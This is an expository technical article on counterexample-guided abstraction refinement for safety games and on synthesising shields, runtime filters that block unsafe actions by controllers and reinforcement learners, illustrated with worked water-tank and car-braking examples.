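# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for safety games and shield synthesis

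## Safety games, shields and abstraction

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a method for analysing systems with too many states to examine one by one. An algorithm groups the states into a coarse model and analyses that instead. If it finds a fault in the model, it checks whether the system has the same fault or whether the grouping introduced it. If the grouping introduced it, the algorithm adds detail at that spot and repeats the analysis. The method comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs, and researchers have since applied it to games between a controller and its environment.

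Safety games are the simplest of these. The controller must keep a system out of bad states forever, while the environment, meaning everything the controller does not command, plays against it. Solving a safety game identifies the states from which the controller can succeed and, for each one, all the actions that are safe to take. Engineers use these sets of safe actions to build shields, which are runtime filters that stop a robot, a vehicle or a learning algorithm from taking an action that could end in a bad state.

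### The game and its winning set

A water tank with one valve is an example of a safety game. The water level is a whole number. Levels 1 to 9 are safe; at 0 or below the tank has run dry, and at 10 or above it has overflowed. In each round the controller chooses "open", which raises the level, or "closed", which lowers it, and the environment chooses whether the level changes by 1 or 2. A play may start at any safe level.

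A safety game consists of a set of states, some of them bad, a set of actions, and, for every state q and action a, a non-empty set T(q, a) of possible next states. In each round, the controller picks an action a and the environment then picks the next state from T(q, a). *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses this form. The resulting infinite sequence of states is called a play. The controller wins the play if it contains no bad state, and otherwise the environment wins. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's choice after every possible history. A controller strategy is winning from a state if the controller wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy. An environment strategy that defeats every controller strategy is a counterstrategy. Finite safety games are determined, meaning that from each state exactly one of the players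 can force a win. *AbsSynthe* (2014), a paper on synthesising circuits from safety requirements, computes the states from which the environment can force a win and uses determinacy to conclude that the controller can force a win from all the others.

A state can be safe and still be lost. A car that races towards a wall is undamaged one metre away from it, but no braking will help any more. The controller therefore has to know which safe states leave it a way to go on, and the tool for finding them is the controllable predecessor, cpre for short. For a set X of states, cpre(X) is the set of states from which the controller can force the game into X in one round:

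cpre(X) = { q : there is an action a with T(q, a) ⊆ X }.

The environment has a cpre of its own, the states in which every action has at least one outcome in X.

The winning set W contains all states from which the controller can stay safe forever. It is the greatest fixed point of the operation X ↦ S ∩ cpre(X), where S is the set of safe states. The computation starts with X₀ = S, and each pass keeps only the states from which the controller can force the next state into the previous set: Xₙ₊₁ = S ∩ cpre(Xₙ). When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is W. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) writes W as νX. S ∩ cpre(X), where ν stands for "greatest fixed point".

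The states that remain at the end are exactly those from which the controller can stay safe forever. Each remaining state is safe and has an action whose outcomes all remain, so the controller can take such an action in every round and never leave the set. In a state removed in pass n, every action has an outcome that is bad or was removed in an earlier pass. The environment can pick such an outcome in every round and reach a bad state within n rounds. If the game is finite, the passes end, because every pass except the last removes at least one state.

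For the tank, the computation stops after the first pass, which removes no levels. The controller can safely open the valve at levels 1 and 2, close it at 8 and 9, and do either in between, so all nine levels are winning. A smaller tank can need more passes. Suppose only levels 1 to 3 were safe. From level 2, "open" may lead to 4 and "closed" to 0, so the first pass removes level 2. The environment can then force the level to 2 by answering "open" at level 1 with a rise of one, or "closed" at level 3 with a drop of one. The second pass therefore removes levels 1 and 3, and the controller loses everywhere. If levels 1 to 4 were safe, the controller would win from all four.

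One can also compute the set of lost states by starting from the bad states and working outwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery drone on a grid of buildings, where a south-west wind can push the drone diagonally. In one cell next to a building, both "north" and "east" may end in the wall, so the cell is lost even though the drone has not hit anything. The computation then adds the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and then in three. This method takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

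*GenSys* (2021) is a solver for games with infinitely many states. It represents each Xₙ as a logical formula over the state variables (for the tank, "1 ≤ level and level ≤ 9") rather than as a list of states, and tests whether one formula implies the next. If the procedure stops, its result is the complete winning set, but with infinitely many states it may not stop.

### The most permissive strategy

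Cano and colleagues define a strategy as a function from histories to sets of permitted actions. They call it winning if it always permits at least one action and every play it permits is safe. One strategy subsumes another if it permits every play the other permits. A winning strategy that subsumes all winning strategies is maximally permissive, so no correct controller can do anything it forbids.

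Every safety game has a maximally permissive winning strategy. In a winning state q, it permits an action a exactly when T(q, a) ⊆ W, that is, when every outcome stays in the winning set W. If a strategy permitted any other action, the environment could move outside W and force a bad state from there. The permitted actions can be chosen freely at each step, because each leads to a state in W, where the strategy again permits at least one action. The strategy depends only on the current state, so it can be implemented as a table.

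In the tank, "open" is safe at levels 1 to 7, because a rise of 2 from level 7 still ends at 9, and "closed" is safe at levels 3 to 9. So 14 of the 18 state-action pairs are safe.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove in *Permissive strategies* that every safety game has a largest winning strategy, and that any game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. To see how other games can lack one, suppose a controller only has to open a gate eventually. Waiting a hundred rounds and then opening it is a winning strategy, and so is waiting a thousand. A strategy that included all of these would have to permit a wait of any finite length, so it could never require the gate to be opened at any particular round. It would therefore permit waiting forever, which loses. A safety violation, by contrast, always happens at some definite round, and checking one step ahead that the play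 stays in the winning set is enough to prevent it.

### Shields before and after the agent

A shield applies the maximally permissive strategy to decisions that another system makes. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems in general. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and some of the errors may be unacceptable.

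They placed the shield either before or after the agent. A shield before the agent, which they call preemptive and later authors call a pre-shield, gives the agent a list of the safe actions in the current state, and the agent chooses from it. A shield after the agent, called a post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen. It lets the action through if all its outcomes stay in W and otherwise replaces it with one whose outcomes all do. At level 8 of the tank, a pre-shield would offer only "closed", while a post-shield would change the agent's "open" to "closed". Both shields give the same guarantee if they are built from the same winning set.

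Pre-shields and post-shields differ in how easily they combine with a learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to attach and leaves the final choice to the learner. Without such a version, a pre-shield is awkward to use. A post-shield fits almost anywhere, even around a finished policy that no longer learns, but overwriting an agent's actions can slow its exploration and make it harder to learn which action earned which reward. Könighofer and colleagues therefore credit the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose how to replace an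 unsafe action, for example with a fixed action such as braking or with the safe action that the learner values most.

Either kind of shield should interfere as little as possible, which makes maximally permissive strategies useful. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) identifies the least restrictive correct pre-shield with the maximally permissive winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar property of their shield. For any action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, where taking the action leads to a violation with non-zero probability no matter how the agent behaves afterwards.

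Their own test case is a larger version of the tank above. It holds 100 litres, loses up to 1 litre a second, and gains 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds at the highest inflow with no outflow adds 6 litres, so a tank at 94 could reach its limit before the controller may close the valve again. The 93-litre threshold comes from solving a game with 602 states, not from the specification. Solving the game and building the shield took less than a second in total. Learners found an optimal way to run the tank with or without the shield, but much faster with it. In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of the run. With a shield and no penalty for corrected actions, the car never crashed and also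 learned faster.

These games are small, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot protect against anything relevant to safety that the model leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to include every possible behaviour of the real environment. They count any play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the controller, since the controller only has to cope with environments that fit the model. They wrote these models by hand. Pranger and Könighofer regard that labour as one of the main reasons why few reinforcement learning practitioners use shields, because it takes considerable expertise to drop irrelevant details from a model while keeping the safety guarantee.

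### Abstraction and its asymmetry

Leaving out detail is unavoidable because the game graph doubles with every yes-or-no feature in the model, so even a linear-time algorithm soon becomes too slow. Könighofer and colleagues say that current shielding methods can handle billions of states, and they expect real applications to need far more. Safety rules about motion can make a game grow quickly. Cano and colleagues consider limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which depend on several successive positions of a vehicle, and they prove that a shield for a rule of order k must in general remember k states. For a road with 100 positions and a limit on jerk, which is of order 3, there are a million histories to consider. The textbook construction, which stores one more state, would have a hundred million.

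An abstraction groups concrete states into abstract states. The groups cover all concrete states, and no group mixes safe states with bad ones. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003) developed a refinement method for games on this basis in *Counterexample-guided Control*. Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008), a seminar handout on that paper, gives the rules for turning a grouping into an abstract game. In each abstract state, the controller keeps only the moves available in every concrete state of the group, while the environment gets every move available in at least one of them.

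Suppose an abstract state covers levels 5 to 9 of the tank and the controller has chosen "open". The environment may start from any of these five levels and raise the level by 1 or 2, so the new level can be anywhere from 6 to 11. The controller may choose only actions that are available at every level in the abstract state. This does not restrict it here, because both valve settings are always available. If the valve jammed shut at level 6, however, the controller could not choose "open" in this abstract state. If the levels in an abstract state have no action in common, the abstract controller cannot move and loses.

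*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) applies the same asymmetry to games that also contain chance moves. The controller has an abstract edge from one group of states to another if every concrete state in the first group has an edge into the second, whereas the environment needs only one such state.

The abstraction deliberately favours the environment. Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues (2000) explain in *Abstract interpretation of game properties* that if a weakened controller beats a strengthened environment, the original controller beats the original environment. Given a winning strategy for the abstract game, the controller at a concrete state q plays the action that the strategy prescribes for the abstract state, or group, containing q. This action is available in q because it is available in every member of the group. When the environment then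 moves to a concrete state, the abstract environment could have moved to the group containing that state, because q is a member that permits the move. The concrete play therefore runs inside an abstract play that follows the winning strategy. That abstract play never enters a bad group, and no group mixes safe and bad states, so the concrete play never enters a bad state.

A controller that loses the abstract game may still win the concrete game. Suppose all nine safe levels of the tank are put into one abstract state. If the controller opens the valve, the environment replies as though the level were 9 and the tank overflows. If the controller closes it, the environment replies as though the level were 1 and the tank runs dry. The controller therefore loses the abstract game at once, although it wins the concrete game from every safe level. The environment treats the level as 9 after one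 move and as 1 after the other, but no single level allows both replies. Such a counterstrategy is called spurious because no counterstrategy in the concrete game matches it.

The controller wins with a slightly finer grouping that puts levels 1 to 4 in one abstract state and 5 to 9 in another. It opens the valve in the lower group, which brings the level to between 2 and 6, and closes it in the upper group, which brings the level to between 3 and 8. A cut after any level from 2 to 7 works, but a cut after level 1 leaves levels 2 to 9 together. In that group, closing the valve can empty the tank and opening it can flood the tank, so the group is lost. Level 1 is lost as well, because opening the valve there always leads into that group.

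### The refinement loop in model checking

Refinement automates the search for a good grouping of states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives a refinement loop for model checking, where there is no controller and the question is whether any run of a system breaks a specification. Its abstraction follows the environment's half of the rule, so one group has a transition to another if at least one state in the first has a transition to a state in the second. If no abstract run breaks the specification, no concrete run does. Otherwise the model checker produces a counterexample, which in the basic case is a path through the groups, and the algorithm replays that path on concrete states. It starts with the initial states in the first group and computes which states it can reach in each later group on the path. If it reaches any state in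 the last group, the counterexample is real and is reported to the user. If the set of reachable states becomes empty on the way, the counterexample is spurious. In the paper's illustration, twelve states form four groups of three, and the abstract path visits the groups in order. The replay reaches states 4, 5 and 6 in the second group but only state 9 in the third, and state 9 has no transition into the fourth. The abstract path exists only because state 7, which the replay never reaches, has such a transition.

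The algorithm rules out this path by splitting the third group so that 7 and 9 are in different groups. It then checks the new model and repeats the cycle. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, so in practice they use a fast method that groups irrelevant states, such as 8 here, with those like 7. On a finite system the loop must end, since groups can only be split until each holds one state, but ideally it ends long before that. Their main trial was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, on which two state-of-the-art model checkers had failed. The loop needed three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

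With a controller in play, a single path no longer proves a defeat, because the environment needs a reply to every action the controller might take. The counterexample is therefore a whole counterstrategy, a tree of replies, and Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar name this as the main difficulty in moving the loop from verification to control. The loop must first check whether a reported defeat is real, and replaying one branch at a time is not enough. In the tank example, each of the environment's two replies is possible at some level, but no single level allows both. The loop must end on the tank as described, because it has finitely many states. That argument does not cover a tank whose level is a real number, where an algorithm could go on splitting intervals forever.

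A shield still needs a rule for what to allow while the refinement loop is running or after it has been stopped early. Grouping the levels into 1 to 4 and 5 to 9 is enough to win, but a shield built from this grouping blocks "closed" at levels 3 and 4 and "open" at levels 5 to 7, even though those actions are safe there. With all nine levels in one abstract state, a shield that permitted only actions proved safe in the abstract game would block both actions at every level.

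## Deciding whether an abstract defeat is real

In *Counterexample-guided Control* (2003), Henzinger and colleagues describe a refinement loop for games that later work has reused and adapted. When the environment wins the abstract game, an operator called Focus computes the concrete states from which the environment could carry out its abstract counterstrategy. If none of these is an initial state, the defeat is spurious. A second operator, Shatter, then splits the groups of concrete states along the sets that Focus computed, and the loop solves the finer game.

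### Counterstrategies as trees

An abstract counterexample tree contains the environment's replies to everything the controller might do. Dahrendorf lists the conditions on such a tree. Its root is a group of initial states. A controller node has at least one outgoing edge for every action that the abstract game offers in its group, and each edge leads to a group the environment can move to in reply. In games that also have states where the environment chooses the move, a node for such states needs an edge for only one move, since the environment can pick the move that suits it. A leaf is either a group of bad states or a group in which the abstract controller has no action left.

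For safety games the tree is finite, because the environment wins only by reaching a leaf, and in a finite abstract game it can do so within as many rounds as there are groups.

In one abstraction of the nine-level tank, all safe levels form one abstract state, "safe", and the bad levels form two more, "dry" and "overflow". The root of the tree is "safe". Its "open" edge leads to the leaf "overflow", and its "closed" edge leads to the leaf "dry".

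### Focus

Focus works from the leaves up to the root. For each node n it takes the group G(n) and keeps a subset R(n), the surviving states, from which the environment can win by the replies below n:

- At a leaf of bad states, every state survives, so R(n) = G(n).
- At a controller node, a state q survives if, for every action a available at q, the node has an edge for a and some outcome in T(q, a) survives at a child along such an edge.
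- At an environment node, a state survives if at least one of the moves in the tree can take it to a surviving state of a child.

The rule for controller nodes also covers a leaf where the abstract controller has no action left. Such a leaf has no edges, so only states that really have no action remain there.

The defeat is real exactly when some state survives at the root. The proof is by induction from the leaves up. If q survives at a controller node, then for every controller action at q, the environment has a concrete reply that leads to a surviving state one level down, and it can continue this way until the play reaches a leaf. If q does not survive, the controller has an action at q for which the tree contains no reply, or one with no outcome among the surviving states one level down. Taking that action prevents the environment from winning by following the tree.

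In the tank example, choosing "open" can make the tank overflow from levels 8 and 9, and choosing "closed" can run it dry from levels 1 and 2. A level belongs to R(root) only if both can happen from it. No level meets this condition, so R(root) is empty and the defeat is spurious.

The three-level tank, which the controller loses, gives the opposite result. With levels 1 to 3 in one group, the tank can overflow from levels 2 and 3 under "open" and run dry from levels 1 and 2 under "closed". Only level 2 is in both sets, so the environment really does win from there.

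Suppose every play in the three-level tank starts at level 1, and the groups are {1} and {2, 3}. Closing the valve empties the tank at once. Opening it leads to {2, 3}, where the environment answers "open" with an overflow and "closed" by emptying the tank. Focus starts at this lower node and keeps only the levels where both replies are possible. Level 2 survives, but level 3 does not, because closing the valve there leaves the tank at 1 or 2. At the root, opening the valve can raise the tank from level 1 to level 2, which survived, so level 1 also survives and the defeat is real. If only level 3 had survived at the lower node, level 1 would still have survived, because the environment can also raise the level by 2. If neither had survived, the controller could have escaped by opening the valve.

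Another way to test a tree is to turn it into a logical formula. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu (2014) do this in *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* for robots that see only part of their surroundings, which Focus does not cover. They write one formula for each sequence of controller actions in the tree, join the formulas into one, and pass the result to a solver. The counterstrategy is genuine if and only if the joint formula is satisfiable. This formula can grow quickly because their robot has four moves, so a tree d rounds deep can contain up to 4^d sequences.

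Focus can often avoid this growth. If the environment's reply depends only on the current group and the controller's action, then the subtrees below two nodes with the same group are identical, and one copy is enough. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca (2014), in *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems*, store their counterexamples this way, as graphs without cycles. A cycle would let the controller keep the play away from the leaves forever, so a winning counterstrategy cannot contain one. Since R(n) depends only on what lies below n, Focus needs to visit each group only once.

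### Shatter

Every state that Focus removes at a controller node has some way to escape from the tree, and Shatter sorts the removed states by how they escape. At a controller node n it returns several sets:

- the surviving set R(n);
- for each action without an edge at n, the removed states in which that action is available;
- for each action with an edge at n, the removed states in which none of its outcomes survives at a child along that edge.

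At an environment node it returns only R(n) and the rest of the group.

The new partition splits the old groups using all these sets. Two states stay in the same group if every set contains both or neither.

For the tank, the surviving set at the root is empty. "Open" cannot overflow from levels 1 to 7, and "closed" cannot run dry from levels 3 to 9. The new groups are therefore {1, 2}, where only "open" is safe, {3, …, 7}, where both are safe, and {8, 9}, where only "closed" is safe.

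The controller now wins from every level. It opens the valve in {1, 2}, which leads to levels 2 to 4, and closes it in {8, 9}, which leads to levels 6 to 8. In the middle group it can do either, since opening leads to levels 4 to 9 and closing to levels 1 to 6. This happens to permit all 14 safe state-action pairs.

Actions without an edge matter when the states in a group differ in what the controller can do. Suppose the valve jams shut at level 5, so that "closed" is the only action there. The abstract controller may use only actions that every member of a group offers, so in the group of all nine levels it has only "closed". The tree has a root and one leaf, "dry". "Closed" can run dry from levels 1 and 2, but the controller could also open the valve at both levels, and the tree contains no reply to that, so neither level survives.

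Shatter returns the levels where "open" is available (all except 5) and the levels where "closed" is harmless (3 to 9). The new groups are {1, 2}, {5} and {3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9}. The controller wins by opening the valve in {1, 2} and closing it in the other two. The last group skips 5 because Shatter does not require the levels in a group to be adjacent.

Henzinger and colleagues also allow environment states, and Dahrendorf's seminar talk on their paper traces a small game with such states. The controller has three states and wins by playing C in state 1, A in state 2 and B in state 3. When all three are in one group, C disappears from the abstract game, and the environment answers A and B by moving to an error state. Shatter separates state 1 because it has an action that the tree does not cover. It also splits the environment's groups into states that can move to the error state and states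 that cannot.

If the controller has no choices, the tree shrinks to a path. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their scheme then includes the known refinement algorithms for verification. These algorithms can still split an abstract state in different places. In the twelve-state illustration by Clarke and colleagues, the replay got stuck at state 9, and only state 7 could continue the path. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) calls states like 9 dead, states like 7 bad, and states like 8, which are neither, isolated. Clarke and colleagues put 8 with 7, whereas Focus, which runs backwards from the end of the path, keeps only 7, and Shatter puts 8 with 9. Either split removes the false path.

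### Why the same tree cannot return

Suppose the environment tries the same replies again after the split. From a new group inside G(n), the replies below n can succeed only if that group lies inside R(n). This holds trivially at a leaf of bad states, since R(n) is the whole group. At a controller node, let H be a new group whose states Focus removed. All members of H belong to the same sets, at least one of which describes a way to escape.

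If the states of H share an action for which the node has no edge, the controller can play that action throughout H in the refined game, and the old tree contains no reply to it. Otherwise they share an action a that has an edge but never leads from H to the surviving states below. When the controller plays a, the environment cannot move from H into any new group that lies within those surviving states, and the old replies already fail from the other new groups. The argument for environment nodes is the same, with the environment's moves in place of a.

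In a spurious tree, no state survives at the root, so the old replies fail from every new group there and the tree cannot reappear. The next round may produce a different spurious tree, but in a finite game this can happen only finitely many times.

The argument requires the states in H to share an escaping action, because the abstract controller must use one action for the whole group. A simpler rule would split every group into surviving states and the rest. On the tank, this rule makes no progress because no level survives at the root, so the group there stays whole and every round produces the same tree.

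Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca describe this simpler rule for a related problem, checking whether a system made of two components behaves as its specification allows when only one of the components is abstracted. They prove that in their setting the two-way split always gives a finer partition. Their program still uses the split from *Counterexample-guided Control*, which they found more efficient because spurious counterexamples of a similar shape do not reappear in later rounds.

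### Objectives beyond safety

Henzinger and colleagues state their algorithm for all omega-regular objectives, which include safety and conditions on what happens infinitely often, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger". The environment can defeat a condition like this one without ever reaching a bad state, by keeping the play in a loop that avoids the charger. Such a counterstrategy has no last round, so it does not fit into a finite tree. Dahrendorf notes that finite graphs, which may contain cycles, replace the trees.

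If the graph has cycles, one pass from the leaves upwards is no longer enough to determine which states remain, because a node can lie below itself. One can instead start with all states in every group and apply the rules of Focus repeatedly until nothing changes. The states that remain are those from which the environment can follow the graph forever or reach one of its leaves. Either way the controller loses, so the test at the root works as before.

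Suppose the tank must stay safe and its level must repeatedly fall to 3 or below. The safe groups are "low" (levels 1 to 3) and "high" (levels 4 to 9). In the abstract game, the environment wins from "high" by answering "open" with an overflow and "closed" by staying in "high", so its graph has an edge from "high" back to itself. The first pass keeps levels 8 and 9, the only ones from which "open" can overflow and "closed" can stay at 4 or above. The second pass requires "closed" to lead to 8 or 9, which is possible only from 9. The third requires "closed" to lead to 9, which is impossible because closing the valve always lowers the level. No level remains, so the defeat is spurious.

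Chatterjee and colleagues extend the approach to games with chance moves and rewards, where the controller wants to secure a certain average reward. In their example the target is 0.5 and the controller could secure 0.7, but the initial abstraction guarantees only 0.15. They first split a group whose members carry different rewards, because the abstraction had assigned all of them the lowest reward. The environment then has another counterstrategy, which holds the average to 0.25. It is also spurious, and splitting an environment group according to which members can make the required move raises the guarantee to 0.6. The loop stops there because 0.6 meets the target.

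For games with infinitely many states, objectives beyond safety remained difficult for much longer. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2023) describe their approach as the first effective one for all of linear temporal logic, a standard language for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". Earlier approaches struggled to establish when a repeated behaviour must end, or were limited to deterministic games with goals that must be met again and again. Azzopardi and colleagues test an abstract counterstrategy by invariant checking, which determines whether a condition holds in every state the system can reach.

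### What the method leaves open

An abstract game often has several counterstrategies, and the loop has to pick one to analyse. If it picks badly, it can miss a real defeat. In the three-level tank, with plays starting at level 1 and the groups {1} and {2, 3}, the environment has a genuine counterstrategy, but it also has a slower one in the abstract game. The slower one answers "open" by staying in {2, 3} on the first visit to that group, and answers with an overflow only on the second.

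At the second visit, level 2 survives as before. At the first visit nothing survives, because opening the valve at level 2 or 3 never leads to level 2. Focus therefore reports a spurious defeat, and Shatter separates level 2 from level 3. The loop has now rebuilt the concrete game, and it needs one more round to find that the controller loses.

There are two ways to avoid the wasted round. The solver can prefer the quickest counterstrategy, for which it only needs to record the pass in which it removed each state and always move to the outcome removed earliest. Alternatively, the tree can contain both replies to "open", since the definition allows several children for one action. A state then survives if either reply works from it, so level 2 survives at the first visit as well, but the tree is larger. Methods that refine without counterexamples don't face this choice.

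How finely to split is also a choice. Shatter sorts the removed states by the full set of actions that let them escape, so with k actions a single controller node can split its group into as many as 2^k parts. The proof that the tree cannot return only requires the removed states in each new group to share one escaping action, and k parts plus the surviving states are always enough for that.

For the tank, this allows one of the winning two-group cuts instead of Shatter's three-group cut. The resulting game is smaller, but a shield built from it blocks some safe actions.

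The same group can also appear at several nodes of the tree, each with its own surviving set, and the new partition has to separate the surviving states from the rest at every one of those nodes. In an example by Chatterjee, Chmélik and Daca, a group of three states occurs three times. Nothing survives at one occurrence, one state survives at another, and the remaining two survive at the third. The group still splits only in two, but a large tree can require many more distinctions.

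Splitting fewer nodes can limit the growth of the partition. Shatter applies to every node of the tree, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues split one group per round and do not prescribe which. Splitting one group at a time keeps the partition small if the groups are chosen well, but it takes more rounds, and each round requires solving a game again.

Early splits are also permanent, because the loop never merges groups. If the tank starts with the groups {1} and {2, …, 9}, Shatter breaks the larger group into {2}, {3, …, 7} and {8, 9}. Levels 1 and 2 need the same treatment, but they stay in separate groups because the initial partition separated them.

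The loop's running time can vary widely between systems. In Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca's model of a six-agent leader election protocol, the abstracted component had about 107,000 states. The loop finished in 24 seconds, after 6 rounds and with 20 groups, while the same check on the full system ran out of memory. On a client-server protocol whose abstracted component had only 3,645 states, the loop needed 84 rounds and 156 groups and took 5.4 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the direct check. Refinement helps when a few distinctions decide the game, but on a small system with many relevant distinctions it can be a hundred times slower than solving the game directly.

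Fu and colleagues describe a robot that has to reach a region and stay there without hitting walls or two moving obstacles. It learns one of its two coordinates only at every other step. The refinement loop started with 11 yes-or-no conditions on the state and took 17 rounds and 5.8 minutes. It ended with 45 conditions and an abstract game with 2,516 states, which the controller won.

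## Three verdicts instead of two

The abstract games of Henzinger and colleagues favour the environment, so they can prove that the controller wins but not that it loses. An abstraction that favours the controller can prove only that the controller loses. An algorithm that uses both abstractions on the same grouping of states can give each group one of three verdicts. A group is proven winning if the controller wins even when the abstraction favours the environment, proven losing if the controller loses even when the abstraction favours the controller, and undetermined otherwise.

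*Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) works out the theory for turn-based games. Besides the two outcomes of a concrete game, a three-valued abstract game has a third, in which neither player is guaranteed to win but either may still have a winning strategy. Further refinement could then settle the game for either player.

De Alfaro and Roy based a refinement algorithm on these verdicts in 2007. It finds the states to split along the border between the undetermined groups and the proven losing ones. It never builds a counterstrategy, so it needs neither Focus nor Shatter.

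### Approximating cpre from both sides

The algorithm applies cpre to concrete states and then rounds the result to whole groups, once down and once up. For a set X of concrete states, under(X) contains the groups that lie entirely inside X, and over(X) contains the groups that have at least one state in X. For a set Y of groups, let ∪Y be the set of all concrete states in those groups. The two approximations of cpre are

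cpre_under(Y) = under(cpre(∪Y)) and cpre_over(Y) = over(cpre(∪Y)).

For the tank with three safe levels and the groups {1} and {2, 3}, cpre({1, 2, 3}) = {1, 3}. Rounding down leaves only the group {1}. Rounding up gives both groups, because {2, 3} contains level 3.

Two greatest fixed points then give the verdicts. With S as the set of safe states, they are

M = νY. under(S) ∩ cpre_under(Y) and P = νY. over(S) ∩ cpre_over(Y).

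The groups in M are proven winning, the groups outside P are proven losing, and the groups in P but not in M are undetermined. Many papers call M the must-win set and P the may-win set.

Both computations start with all safe groups and remove groups until nothing changes. The first, which produces M, removes a group if it contains any state from which the controller cannot force the play into the remaining groups. From every state in M, the controller can therefore keep the play in M and stay safe forever. The second, which produces P, removes a group only if the controller cannot force the play into the remaining groups from any state in it. A group that contains a winning state is never removed, so every group outside P contains only lost states.

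An undetermined group need not contain both winning and lost states. In the three-level tank, the group {1} is undetermined even though its only member is lost. Opening the valve at level 1 leads to the group {2, 3}, which stays in P because the controller can survive one more round from level 3.

### The refinement algorithm

Neis (2008), in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, gives the version for safety games. It starts from a grouping that mixes neither safe states with bad ones nor initial states with others, and runs as follows:

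1. Compute M and P.
2. If no group of initial states is in P, report that the controller loses.
3. If a group of initial states is in M, report that the controller wins.
4. Otherwise choose an undetermined group g that contains at least one state from which the environment can force the play out of P in one round.
5. Split g in two. One part contains all such states, and the other part contains the rest.
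6. Return to step 1.

Step 3 checks whether the controller can win from at least one initial state. Walker and Ryzhyk's *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis* requires a win from every initial state and changes the test accordingly. A shield needs a verdict on every state the system might enter, so its loop skips steps 2 and 3 and runs until no group is undetermined.

As long as some group is undetermined, step 4 always finds a group to split. If there were no group to split, the environment could not force the play out of P from any state in P. The controller could then keep the play in P forever, and the first fixed point would have put all of P into M.

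Each split also proves at least one more concrete state losing, so a finite game needs at most as many splits as it has lost states. The states in the first part are lost because the environment can force the play from each of them into a proven losing group, so the next round removes this part from P. The second part is not empty, since g would not be in P if the environment could force the play out from all its states. For infinite games, Neis gives a finite region algebra as a sufficient condition for termination. This is a finite family of state sets closed under the operations that the algorithm uses.

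### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall. Its state is (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall, from 0 to 9, and v is the speed, from 0 to 3. In each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than the distance left, but stopping at distance 0 is safe. The driver is the controller, and the environment has no choices.

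There are 40 safe states, from (0, 0) to (9, 3). A driver who brakes as hard as possible from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v−1)/2, so the driver wins exactly when d is at least v(v−1)/2. Any distance is enough at speeds 0 and 1, but the car needs at least 1 at speed 2 and at least 3 at speed 3. The lost states are (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3), which leaves 36 winning states.

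Suppose the algorithm starts with all 40 safe states in one group. From three of them, (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), the car crashes in the next step whatever the driver does, so the group is not in M. The driver can avoid a crash from the other 37 states, so the group stays in P. The group is therefore undetermined. The first split separates the three states from the 37.

The second round proves the group of three losing. The group of 37 is still undetermined because of (2, 3), where the driver's best move is to brake to speed 2. That takes the car to (0, 2), which is now proven losing. The second split isolates (2, 3). From each of the remaining 36 states the driver can reach another of the 36, so the third round proves all of them winning.

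Until then, the algorithm has not proved any state winning, although 36 of the 40 are. It proves a group winning only if the group contains no lost states, and all 36 winning states still share one group with at least one lost state. The earlier splits do not help because they only separate lost states from the rest.

The undetermined group shrinks from 40 states to 37 and then 36. These three groups are the sets X₀, X₁ and X₂ that the fixed-point computation on the concrete game would produce. They match whenever the algorithm starts with a single safe group, because each split removes the states that the next concrete pass would remove. The group is proven winning only when no more states need to be removed. If the loop stops after the first split, a shield must handle 37 undetermined states, of which only one is lost.

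A different initial grouping gives results sooner. Suppose one group contains all states with speed 0 or 1, a second contains those with speed 2, and a third contains those with speed 3. The algorithm immediately proves that the first group, which has 20 states, is winning, because the driver can always stop from speed 1 without moving further. The other two groups are undetermined, and both contain states that must crash in the next step, so the algorithm may split either.

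If it splits the speed-2 group first, it proves (0, 2) losing and the other nine states in the group winning, since braking leads to speed 1. The environment now wins from (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3), so one more split separates these from the rest of the speed-3 group and proves the other seven winning.

| Splits made | One initial group: winning / undetermined / losing | Grouped by speed: winning / undetermined / losing |
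|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 40 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 0 |
| 1 | 0 / 37 / 3 | 29 / 10 / 1 |
| 2 | 36 / 0 / 4 | 36 / 0 / 4 |

Splitting the speed-3 group first requires an extra split. The algorithm can then separate only (0, 3) and (1, 3), because (0, 2) still belongs to an undetermined group. It has to return to (2, 3) after it splits the speed-2 group. Neis's algorithm does not specify which group to split first.

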